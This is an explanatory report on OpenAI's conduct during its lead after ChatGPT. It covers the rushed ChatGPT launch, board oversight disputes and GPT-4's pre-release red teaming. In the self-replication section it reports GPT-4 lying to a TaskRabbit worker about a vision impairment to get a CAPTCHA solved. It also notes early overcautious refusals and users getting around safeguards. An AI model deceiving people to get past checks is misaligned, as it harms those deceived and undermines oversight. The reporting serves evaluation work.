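# OpenAI's conduct during its lead after ChatGPT's release in late 2022

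## OpenAI's lead and the question of its pace

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT quickly put OpenAI ahead of every competitor in public use. GPT-4, the language model that followed in March 2023, also put it ahead on most tests of ability. Google, a far larger company, spent the rest of that year catching up, as did Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI leaders had founded. By March 2024 both had models about as good as GPT-4.

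For about a year, then, OpenAI had a clear lead over other developers. Some people expect a developer with such a lead to use it to be more cautious, by testing for longer, releasing less, or waiting before building something stronger. Did OpenAI do that?

### The company and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman among its founders. By 2022 the nonprofit's board governed a for-profit company that could take investors' money, with Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* described two safeguards in this arrangement. A cap on shareholders' returns was meant to reduce the incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. The nonprofit could also override the for-profit side's interests, and even cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

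Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and committed a much larger sum in January 2023. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents on the deal, reported that Altman's team would effectively hand Microsoft control of OpenAI until the company had earned enough to repay Microsoft's capital and more. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a nonprofit firmly in charge. At the least, the board had the formal power to put safety first while the company owed a large debt to an investor with products to sell. OpenAI has since restructured, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes the new structure as a step towards a stock-market listing.

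OpenAI's best-known statement about racing is its 2018 Charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that came close to AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

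This promise applies only when someone else is ahead. The Charter does not commit OpenAI to slow down when it holds the lead, and another clause weighs against slowing down. OpenAI believed it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

Staff argued about racing at the time. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 about a company-wide meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained his departure. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam thought Musk wanted to race towards AGI and told him this was reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

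OpenAI came closest to a promise about its own pace in the February 2023 essay. The company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, including accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It also expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". OpenAI didn't attach a date or threshold to any of these statements. The essay also argued for releasing models early, on the grounds that society adapts better to a series of small steps than to one large one, and that a developer learns from real use while the stakes are low. By that reasoning a quick release can be the careful choice, which makes it harder to judge OpenAI's caution from its release dates.

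The Charter's promise remained in place throughout OpenAI's lead, but OpenAI has since moved away from it. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles* and wrote instead that he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's commitment to step aside.

### Three meanings of "slowing down"

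Racing pressure, the push to move faster or take less care because a rival might get there first, should fall as a company's lead grows. Three more months of testing could lose it the market if a rival is close behind, but the risk is much smaller if the nearest rival is a year away. Formal models of AI races start from much the same trade-off. One objection is that a lead earns money only while it lasts, so the leading company may move faster to keep it.

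Either way, "slowing down" can refer to three different things:

- **Time from training to release** is the interval between the end of a model's main training and its public release. Testers can use it to look for dangerous behaviour, and engineers to fix what they find.
- **Product pace** is how often a company ships new products or features, whether or not they rest on a new model.
- **Training pace** is how soon a company starts training the next, more capable model.

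A company can train models, release them and launch products at different paces. It can hold a finished model for months while it sells a chatbot built on an older one, or launch something every few weeks while no larger model is in training. Each pace carries different risks. A long wait before release protects the public from that model but does not delay its successor. For anyone worried mainly about systems far more capable than GPT-4, training pace matters most. Product pace mainly affects rivals, who respond to what they can see customers using.

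### How long the lead lasted

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match what that developer already has. No test measures this directly, but benchmark scores and release dates allow a reasonable estimate. The companies' own reports repeatedly cite two benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval is a set of small Python programming tasks.

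On Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS started in 2023, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. LMSYS turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, where only the difference between two ratings has meaning. A model rated *d* points above another should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. That is 64 percent for a gap of 100 points and 76 percent for a gap of 200, the figures in *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side*.

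| Date | Developer and model | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Google, Flan-PaLM (research only) | 75.2 | – | – |
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI, GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | 70.0 | 48.1 | 3rd, 1155 (May 2023) |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 86.4 | 67.0 | 1st, 1274 (May 2023) |
| Mar 2023 | Anthropic, Claude v1 | – | – | 2nd, 1224 (May 2023) |
| May 2023 | Google, PaLM 2 | 78.4 | – | 6th, 1042 (late May 2023) |
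| July 2023 | Anthropic, Claude 2 | 78.5 | 70.0 | – |
| Dec 2023 | Google, Gemini Ultra (announced) | 83.7 | 74.4 | – |
| Jan 2024 | Google, Bard with a new Gemini Pro | – | – | level with GPT-4 |
| Mar 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.9 | 1st, 1253 (GPT-4: 1251) |

The MMLU scores come from prompts with five worked examples, and Claude 2 also reasoned step by step before answering. Arena ratings from different months are not comparable because the pool of models and votes kept changing.

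The second row shows that the model behind ChatGPT did not lead Google's on MMLU when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-3.5 at 70.0, just under the 70.7 of Google's U-PaLM and well under Flan-PaLM. GPT-3.5 did lead in programming, with 48.1 against 26.2 for Google's PaLM. OpenAI's advantage in those first months was mostly that the public could use its model, though it had also trained GPT-4 and not yet released it.

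GPT-4 beat the best outside language model on all seven academic benchmarks that OpenAI reported, including by almost 16 points on MMLU. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Outsiders could therefore see that the gap was large, but not what it would take to close it.

People who voted in the Arena saw less of a gap, at least with Anthropic. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) put GPT-4 50 points above Claude v1, which under the rating formula means it would win about 57 percent of their contests. The sample was small, with 13,000 votes across 13 models. Google was much further back. Two weeks later the same leaderboard, now run by Arena, had PaLM 2's chat version in sixth place, just below Vicuna, which LMSYS had built on a free model from Meta. In July, Claude 2 passed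 GPT-4's launch score on HumanEval. So "no close competitor" describes OpenAI's position in mid-2023 rather well against Google but less well against Anthropic.

The earliest defensible date for another company matching GPT-4 is December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, against 87.3 for GPT-4. Google got both figures with an unusual procedure in which the model worked through each question up to 32 times and gave the consensus answer if enough attempts agreed, and otherwise its single most likely answer. With the usual five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 led 86.4 to 83.7. On other benchmarks the two were often within a point of each other. On competition mathematics, for instance, Gemini Ultra scored 53.2 and GPT-4 scored 52.9. The two models were roughly equal, but the public could not yet use Gemini Ultra.

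In late January 2024, Google added a new version of Gemini Pro, its second-tier model, to its chatbot Bard. Arena users rated it about level with GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024). Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's paper, put it barely ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU and almost 18 points ahead on HumanEval. Later that month, Opus became the first model from another company to top the Arena since GPT-4's release. MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking* gave the ratings as 1253 and 1251, a difference so small that users would be expected to prefer each model about half the time.

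Most of Anthropic's comparisons used GPT-4's scores from a year earlier, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. The forum post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* concluded from those results that GPT-4 Turbo still seemed to be ahead. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that another update had returned OpenAI to first place by 12 April. Rivals had caught up with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but it was less clear whether they had caught up with OpenAI's best model at the time.

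All this puts the capability lead at nine to twelve months, counted from GPT-4's release. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) favored the upper end, writing that GPT-4 was over a year old and "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". Counting from the end of GPT-4's training, about seven months before its release, gives sixteen to nineteen months. That somewhat overstates OpenAI's lead, because Google and Anthropic must also have had their models for a while before announcing them.

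### Two uncontested years

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a longer lead. In a podcast interview in December 2024, almost exactly two years after ChatGPT's release, he said of Microsoft and OpenAI that "we've had two years of runway" and called those years "pretty much uncontested". Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella claims OpenAI had two years of runway* also quotes him as doubting that any company would build such a lead with a foundation model again.

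Nadella's statement is too generous to OpenAI's models, since Claude 3 Opus had topped the Arena nine months before he spoke. It is more accurate about customers, which is also where Microsoft's interest lay. The Decoder reported that in the same interview he credited the alliance with winning Shopify, Stripe and Spotify, which had used Amazon's or Google's cloud services. He was also pleased that Apple had chosen ChatGPT for its own partnership. Nadella was an interested party, though, and he gave only examples, not market shares.

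Still, a commercial lead can outlast a technical one. A rival can catch up on a benchmark with a single release, but potential customers have to hear about the model, try it, and then rewrite software or renegotiate contracts before they switch. Most casual users never look at a leaderboard. When Claude 3 took first place in March 2024, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT still dominated among ordinary users. It expected Anthropic to gain faster with businesses that build on the models directly, partly because companies had learned from the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership not to depend on one supplier.

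The shorter lead is the right one for testing whether leaders slow down. From March 2023 until about the end of that year, OpenAI was ahead in both models and customers. After that, it still had many customers to defend, but at least one rival had a comparable model.

### The record and the trial

Evidence about what OpenAI decided, and why, comes from people with something at stake. The company's documents give precise dates and test scores, but OpenAI wrote them for customers, regulators and possible recruits as well as for researchers. The journalists Karen Hao (*Empire of AI*) and Keach Hagey (*The Optimist*) both published books on the company in 2025, based on interviews with people involved in the events.

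In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed with Lawfare's Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). It draws on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded their own AI companies, which is a reason to look for a second source but doesn't make the memos wrong.

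Witnesses testified under oath the same spring in Musk v. Altman. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in late April 2026, and on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury took less than two hours to decide, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

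The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations themselves, according to the verdict form cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, and none of the claims depended on how fast it released or trained its models. Musk announced an appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested it would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

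The trial produced useful testimony under oath and cross-examination, but most of the witnesses stood to gain or lose. Musk owns a competitor, xAI. Achiam, who told the story of the jackass trophy, acknowledged a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers pressed Altman on OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but according to KTVU he joined in August 2024, when the capability lead was already gone.

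## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

By autumn 2022 OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4, and staff were preparing to release it early the next year. In mid-November executives told them to release a chatbot, ChatGPT, first, using an older model, in two weeks. OpenAI's lead with the public began with that order, but at least some of the people behind it thought a rival was about to get ahead of them.

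### Thirteen days

Kevin Roose of the New York Times gave an early account of the decision to release ChatGPT in a column on 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in the blog post *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Three people who knew about OpenAI's workings told Roose that the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it, but that its top executives changed their minds. Some worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also reasoned that quickly releasing a chatbot built on an older model would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4.

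An executive told staff that the project would be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" and would be free to the public. The announcement confused some employees, who had been working towards GPT-4 all year. According to Roose, the launch followed thirteen days later, which puts the announcement on about 17 November.

In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) traced the chatbot back to early 2022. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was powerful, but it was hard to make it produce exactly what a user wanted. One team proposed to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A chatbot seemed a good place to try it, because people's replies would show whether an answer had been useful. OpenAI gave the result to test users, who weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions,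 but it lacked the right data to train them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot after all was almost a "Hail Mary", a last attempt with little chance of success.

Roose did not say which rivals the executives had in mind, but Karen Hao named Anthropic. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, which she and Charlie Warzel published in the Atlantic in November 2023, described rumours within OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reported that the executives had heard it would come out soon, but that Anthropic planned no imminent release. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but was holding it back.

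OpenAI could not respond to Anthropic with GPT-4, because it had not yet turned the model into a finished chatbot. Roose described GPT-4 as "nearly ready" in November, but OpenAI did not release it to the public until mid-March. If executives wanted to release a chatbot before the end of the year, they had to use GPT-3.5.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the publicity consisted of a blog post and one tweet from Altman.

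### What OpenAI expected, and what happened

Some employees who knew about the launch started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). Hao's book reports that OpenAI also prepared enough server capacity for 100,000 users. Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days, ten times the highest guess. Altman later told investors that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

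The low guesses were reasonable. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released a few months earlier, had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another AI system, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees used the company's best models every day and thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

The low expectations left the company less prepared. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. It often went down because OpenAI ran out of computing power, and users found ways around some of its safety features.

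Altman tried to play down ChatGPT's success. When Brockman tweeted in December that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Roose. People familiar with Altman's views said he feared that hype would provoke a regulatory backlash or inflate expectations of later models. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid drawing rivals' attention to its lead, though nobody in Roose's column gives that reason.

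The number of people using ChatGPT after two months is less certain. The famous figure is 100 million, which would make it one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, noted that this number came from SimilarWeb, a firm that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. He put more trust in Roose's figures of more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, which came from two people who knew the company's numbers. Even 30 million would be unusually fast growth, since Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million.

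### Why an old model caused such a stir

By November 2022, developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 for more than eight months through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Most people have no use for an API, but they could use ChatGPT just by signing up for a free account and typing a question.

Within a day of the launch, a software executive had used ChatGPT to debug code, a food blogger had asked it for a cookie recipe, an engineer had used it to write a *Seinfeld* script, and a dermatologist had asked it medical questions. OpenAI's test users had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, but the public could see the conversations other people were posting online. These examples probably helped ChatGPT more than any instructions from OpenAI could have.

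BlenderBot was a public chatbot too, so easy access can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had spent months training its model to respond to what people asked, and the model could keep up a long conversation on almost any subject. The company also let it talk fairly freely about politics, sex and religion. Some executives, including Altman, had found the safeguards on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 heavy-handed.

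ChatGPT's success had little to do with accuracy. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training, told The Verge. Rivals at larger companies complained, with some justification given the MMLU scores of Google's research models, that the underlying technology was not very new. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a commercial lead that did not depend on having the best model. The executives' fear therefore made some sense, since another company with a merely decent chatbot might have gained the same lead over OpenAI.

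### Fear of a rival, or a research preview?

OpenAI's leaders do not mention a rival in their accounts of ChatGPT's release. They called it a "low-key research preview", a phrase that became such a joke inside the company that employees put it on laptop stickers. Brockman says in Kahn's article, which appeared nine days before Roose's column, that testers had not taken to the chatbot and that the company decided to try it on the public. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, says its popularity surprised her. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board a year after the launch, later described ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful the company's models were in conversation.

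Much of this fits Roose's account, which also says that OpenAI wanted feedback. A company can want both to learn from users and to beat a competitor. "Low-key research preview" mostly describes how ChatGPT was launched, which was free, with little publicity and an older model. That kind of launch would also suit a company that wanted to release first without promising much.

The accounts differ on the timing. The wish for feedback explains why OpenAI would release something before GPT-4, since lessons learned after GPT-4's launch would have come too late to shape it. It doesn't explain why staff had only two weeks when the chatbot had existed for months, but a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch would.

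The low expectations are hard to reconcile with the rivalry account, though, because it is unclear why OpenAI would hurry to release something it thought fewer than 100,000 people would try. Roose's word "upstage" suggests one explanation, that executives worried more about prestige than about customers. Being second would have been embarrassing for a company that thought of itself as the leader, perhaps more so if its own former staff had founded the company in front.

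Money is another possible motive. OpenAI was raising a large round of investment when it released ChatGPT, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the two. Documents that Fortune had seen projected a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022, before employee stock options, on revenue of just under $30 million. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. The betting pool supports OpenAI's account, since a chatbot that staff expected to be a minor curiosity would have done little to attract investors.

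The evidence for the rumour comes from interviews with journalists. Roose's sources were anonymous because OpenAI had not authorised them to speak, and the company declined to comment. Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Hao in *The Saga at OpenAI*, wrote that the Atlantic article drew on ten current and former employees. Hao's book also relies on interviews, and it is the source for the important detail that Anthropic was not about to launch anything. Roose and Hao may have spoken to some of the same people, so their accounts are not fully independent. Both describe the hurried order and the worry about competitors, and Roose wrote only about eleven weeks after the announcement to staff.

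Brockman, Murati and Fedus, who gave the other account, spoke on the record, but they had an obvious interest in a story about research and luck, and none of them addressed the claim about Anthropic in the remarks quoted here. The witnesses who discussed the launch in Musk v. Altman in 2026 were mainly asked whether Altman had told the board. Their testimony does not directly support the Anthropic rumour, nor does it contradict it. The rivalry account is probably right about why OpenAI moved so suddenly, but it still rests on unnamed sources.

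### What the board knew

The nonprofit board had the power to overrule the company on safety grounds. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were members, so the complaint about how the board learned of ChatGPT comes from the outside directors. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had joined the board in 2021, made it publicly in a podcast in May 2024. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, as reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

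Toner repeated it under oath two years later, in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury. Reports differ slightly on how she found out about the release. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, report that she saw screenshots on Twitter. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. No executive told her in either account. Toner said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being very informed. She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him.

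Two other former directors support her. Tasha McCauley testified about a wider pattern of Altman not being open enough with the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the decision to launch ChatGPT among the things he failed to tell the board. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors seriously doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them.

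Shivon Zilis, who was on the board from 2020 to 2023, said that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally, and that the directors discussed it at a board meeting. The directors must have objected after the release, since the fuller quotation concerns a launch they had heard nothing about, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) makes it sound as though they objected while OpenAI was still preparing it. At least in Zilis's account, they were upset that the board had not been told, and she did not say that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release.

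Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Local News Matters (2026) reported that she considered Altman a friend and had voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk was attacking in court. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman, which gives them a reason to stress his failings. Still, all three directors give the same basic account despite their different loyalties.

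OpenAI did not really dispute this in its reply. Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in the Economist in May 2024. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes their argument that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, implying that there had not been much to report. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected to a similar argument from an anonymous poster, writing that a tool for programmers is not the same as a product for consumers.

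In court, Altman was conciliatory about the board but admitted little. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the directors, according to Lopatto and Field. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", DW reported.

Taylor and Summers have a reasonable case if one looks only at what people expected on 29 November. A chief executive does not normally call the directors about a free demo that might attract 100,000 people. The case is weaker if Roose and Hao are right that executives changed the plan for the company's next launch and gave staff two weeks to carry out the new one, partly because they feared a competitor. A board whose job was to guard against the kind of race the Charter warned about had good reason to want to know, however small the product looked. Once ChatGPT was growing by hundreds of thousands of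 users a day, the company plainly had something to report.

### Acting on a rumour

By Hao's account, OpenAI hurried because of a threat that did not exist. It had originally planned to release a chatbot with GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. The rumour therefore probably brought the boom forward by about that long, or perhaps less, since another company might have launched a chatbot in between. Roose's sources spoke of rivals in general, so the executives might have been nervous even if they had known the truth about Anthropic.

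People at OpenAI were nervous despite having GPT-4, which turned out to be well ahead of anything their competitors released for most of 2023. One reason is that a developer knows how good its own unreleased model is but has to guess at everyone else's, and the pressure to race depends on that guess. The other reason is that they feared losing the public's attention to a rival that released a chatbot first, and having a more capable model did not protect them from that.

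OpenAI also moved early because doing so seemed to take little effort and carry little risk. The model was already on the market, the chatbot existed, and hardly anyone was expected to notice. When a precaution seems this easy and safe, even a shaky rumour is enough to justify it. If the release had been harder or more dangerous, the executives might have checked the story or ignored it, so the episode is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that its own staff thought dangerous.

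ChatGPT's release is evidence against the idea that leaders slow down, but only in how fast they release products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT sooner than it had planned, while it held a stronger model, GPT-4, that nobody outside the company could match. It did not release GPT-4 any earlier as a result.

The competition that executives had imagined soon became real. By early February Google had declared a "code red", the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT, which it had released as a research preview nine weeks before. Altman testified that after ChatGPT "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", for research and for serving the public.

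People inside the company drew opposite lessons from the release. Hao told Hendrix that the staff who wanted to build products saw proof of how much money the technology could make, and pushed to launch more. Those who feared catastrophe saw huge numbers of people using the system in ways OpenAI had not expected, including abusive ones, and thought the company should slow down.

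## The seven months between GPT-4's training and its release

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, more than three months before it launched ChatGPT, but it did not release the model until 14 March 2023. It spent much of the time in between looking for dangerous behaviour and training the model to avoid it. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI used its lead to be careful.

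Most of the detail comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's own report on the model's risks. It compares an early version of GPT-4, which had learned to follow instructions but had few safeguards, with the launch version, which had gone through all the extra training OpenAI did before release.

### The outside testers

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red teaming, an organised attempt to find a system's flaws and dangerous behaviour before release. More than 50 people took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They attacked successive versions of the model, and OpenAI added safeguards between rounds.

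The weapons specialists found that GPT-4 would mainly help people with no scientific training, because it could retrieve public information that was hard to find. In some cases it saved several hours of research. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers tended to contain mistakes. The cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them. It wrote convincing phishing emails when given background on the target.

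One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not explain why. The drug was fairly harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

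OpenAI acknowledged that it had drawn its testers largely from universities and industry in English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for. They tested early versions of the model and forerunners of the launch version. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. It had already tested similar versions, but four days would not have been long enough to fix a serious new problem.

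In its technical report, OpenAI thanked the outside testers by name and added that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". At least one of them, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had doubts about red teaming as an approach. He said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023) that red teamers mostly look for ways to break the system itself, and he was more worried about what GPT-4 might do to institutions and to public trust. He proposed "violet teaming", in which a developer works out which institutions a model threatens and helps people use the same model to build defences, such as fraud detection tools, ideally before releasing it. Ovadya didn't expect developers to slow down, because "the economic incentives aren't there".

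### The test for self-replication

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new servers and avoid a shutdown without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated what this system could do with a cloud server and a small amount of money.

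ARC gave GPT-4 tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces. In the best-known test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was, then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

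GPT-4 had more help than this story suggests. Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team, said in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that a person had acted as the model's web browser, clicking links and describing pages at its request. She had expected developers to automate browsing soon, and by the time of the interview they had.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own. In a typical failure Barnes described, GPT-4 could list all the steps of a phishing campaign but tried to send the link before it had built the website.

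The test had two main gaps: ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. ARC tried to make up for the lack of fine-tuning by letting people pick the best of several outputs or correct mistakes such as invented facts. GPT-4 failed even with this help, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. The failure to test the launch version is harder to excuse. By OpenAI's account, that version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, and weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for ARC to test the launch version with its own fine-tuning, even though OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge the risk until ARC had done so.

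ARC agreed that its testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons". The quote appears in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, an assessment of the whole process by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. ARC hoped that tests would become more rigorous as models became more capable. In June, it was still working out when it would tell a company not to release a model. Barnes also wanted companies to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, since use inside the company could be almost as risky as a public release. OpenAI had tested some earlier versions of GPT-4 itself, but only began to recruit outside experts in the month that training ended.

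### Training against harmful answers

OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain the model. Its main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. After this training, GPT-4 sometimes answered dangerous requests and sometimes refused harmless ones. For instance, when asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version responded with a short lecture on smoking.

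OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward. A separate copy of GPT-4 read each request and answer, then used a written multiple-choice guide to classify the answer as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, harmful content or a safe reply. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into the most similar permitted ones, so that GPT-4 would learn the boundary between them.

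Another procedure dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. GPT-4 answered a question, listed the errors in its answer, rewrote it and checked it again, up to five times. OpenAI then trained the model on pairs of faulty and corrected answers. It also used ChatGPT replies that users had marked as false, so the feedback that executives had hoped to get from ChatGPT's early release did help improve GPT-4.

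OpenAI reported large gains over GPT-3.5:

- GPT-4 responded to 82 percent fewer requests for disallowed content.
- It followed OpenAI's policies 29 percent more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm.
- It produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48 percent.
- It scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding things to a text it had been given.

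The 82 percent figure is relative, so for every 100 disallowed requests that GPT-3.5 would have answered, GPT-4 would have answered about 18. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* also used a relative figure, reporting that GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely to give factual responses. If that refers to the same test as the 19-point gain, GPT-3.5 scored a little under 50 percent and GPT-4 about 67, which means GPT-4 failed about a third of the questions, which OpenAI had designed to trip models up.

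Before the extra training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right. The training made that match significantly worse, according to OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI called the safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases", and users could still get around them with specially written prompts. FAS cited a system card example in which GPT-4 agreed to write a program that rated people's attractiveness by gender and race. Fortune (2023) reported that the model could still help someone find ways to make improvised chemical weapons from household products. It also noted that OpenAI told users to take "great care" with the model in high-stakes situations but had already put it on sale to ChatGPT subscribers and businesses.

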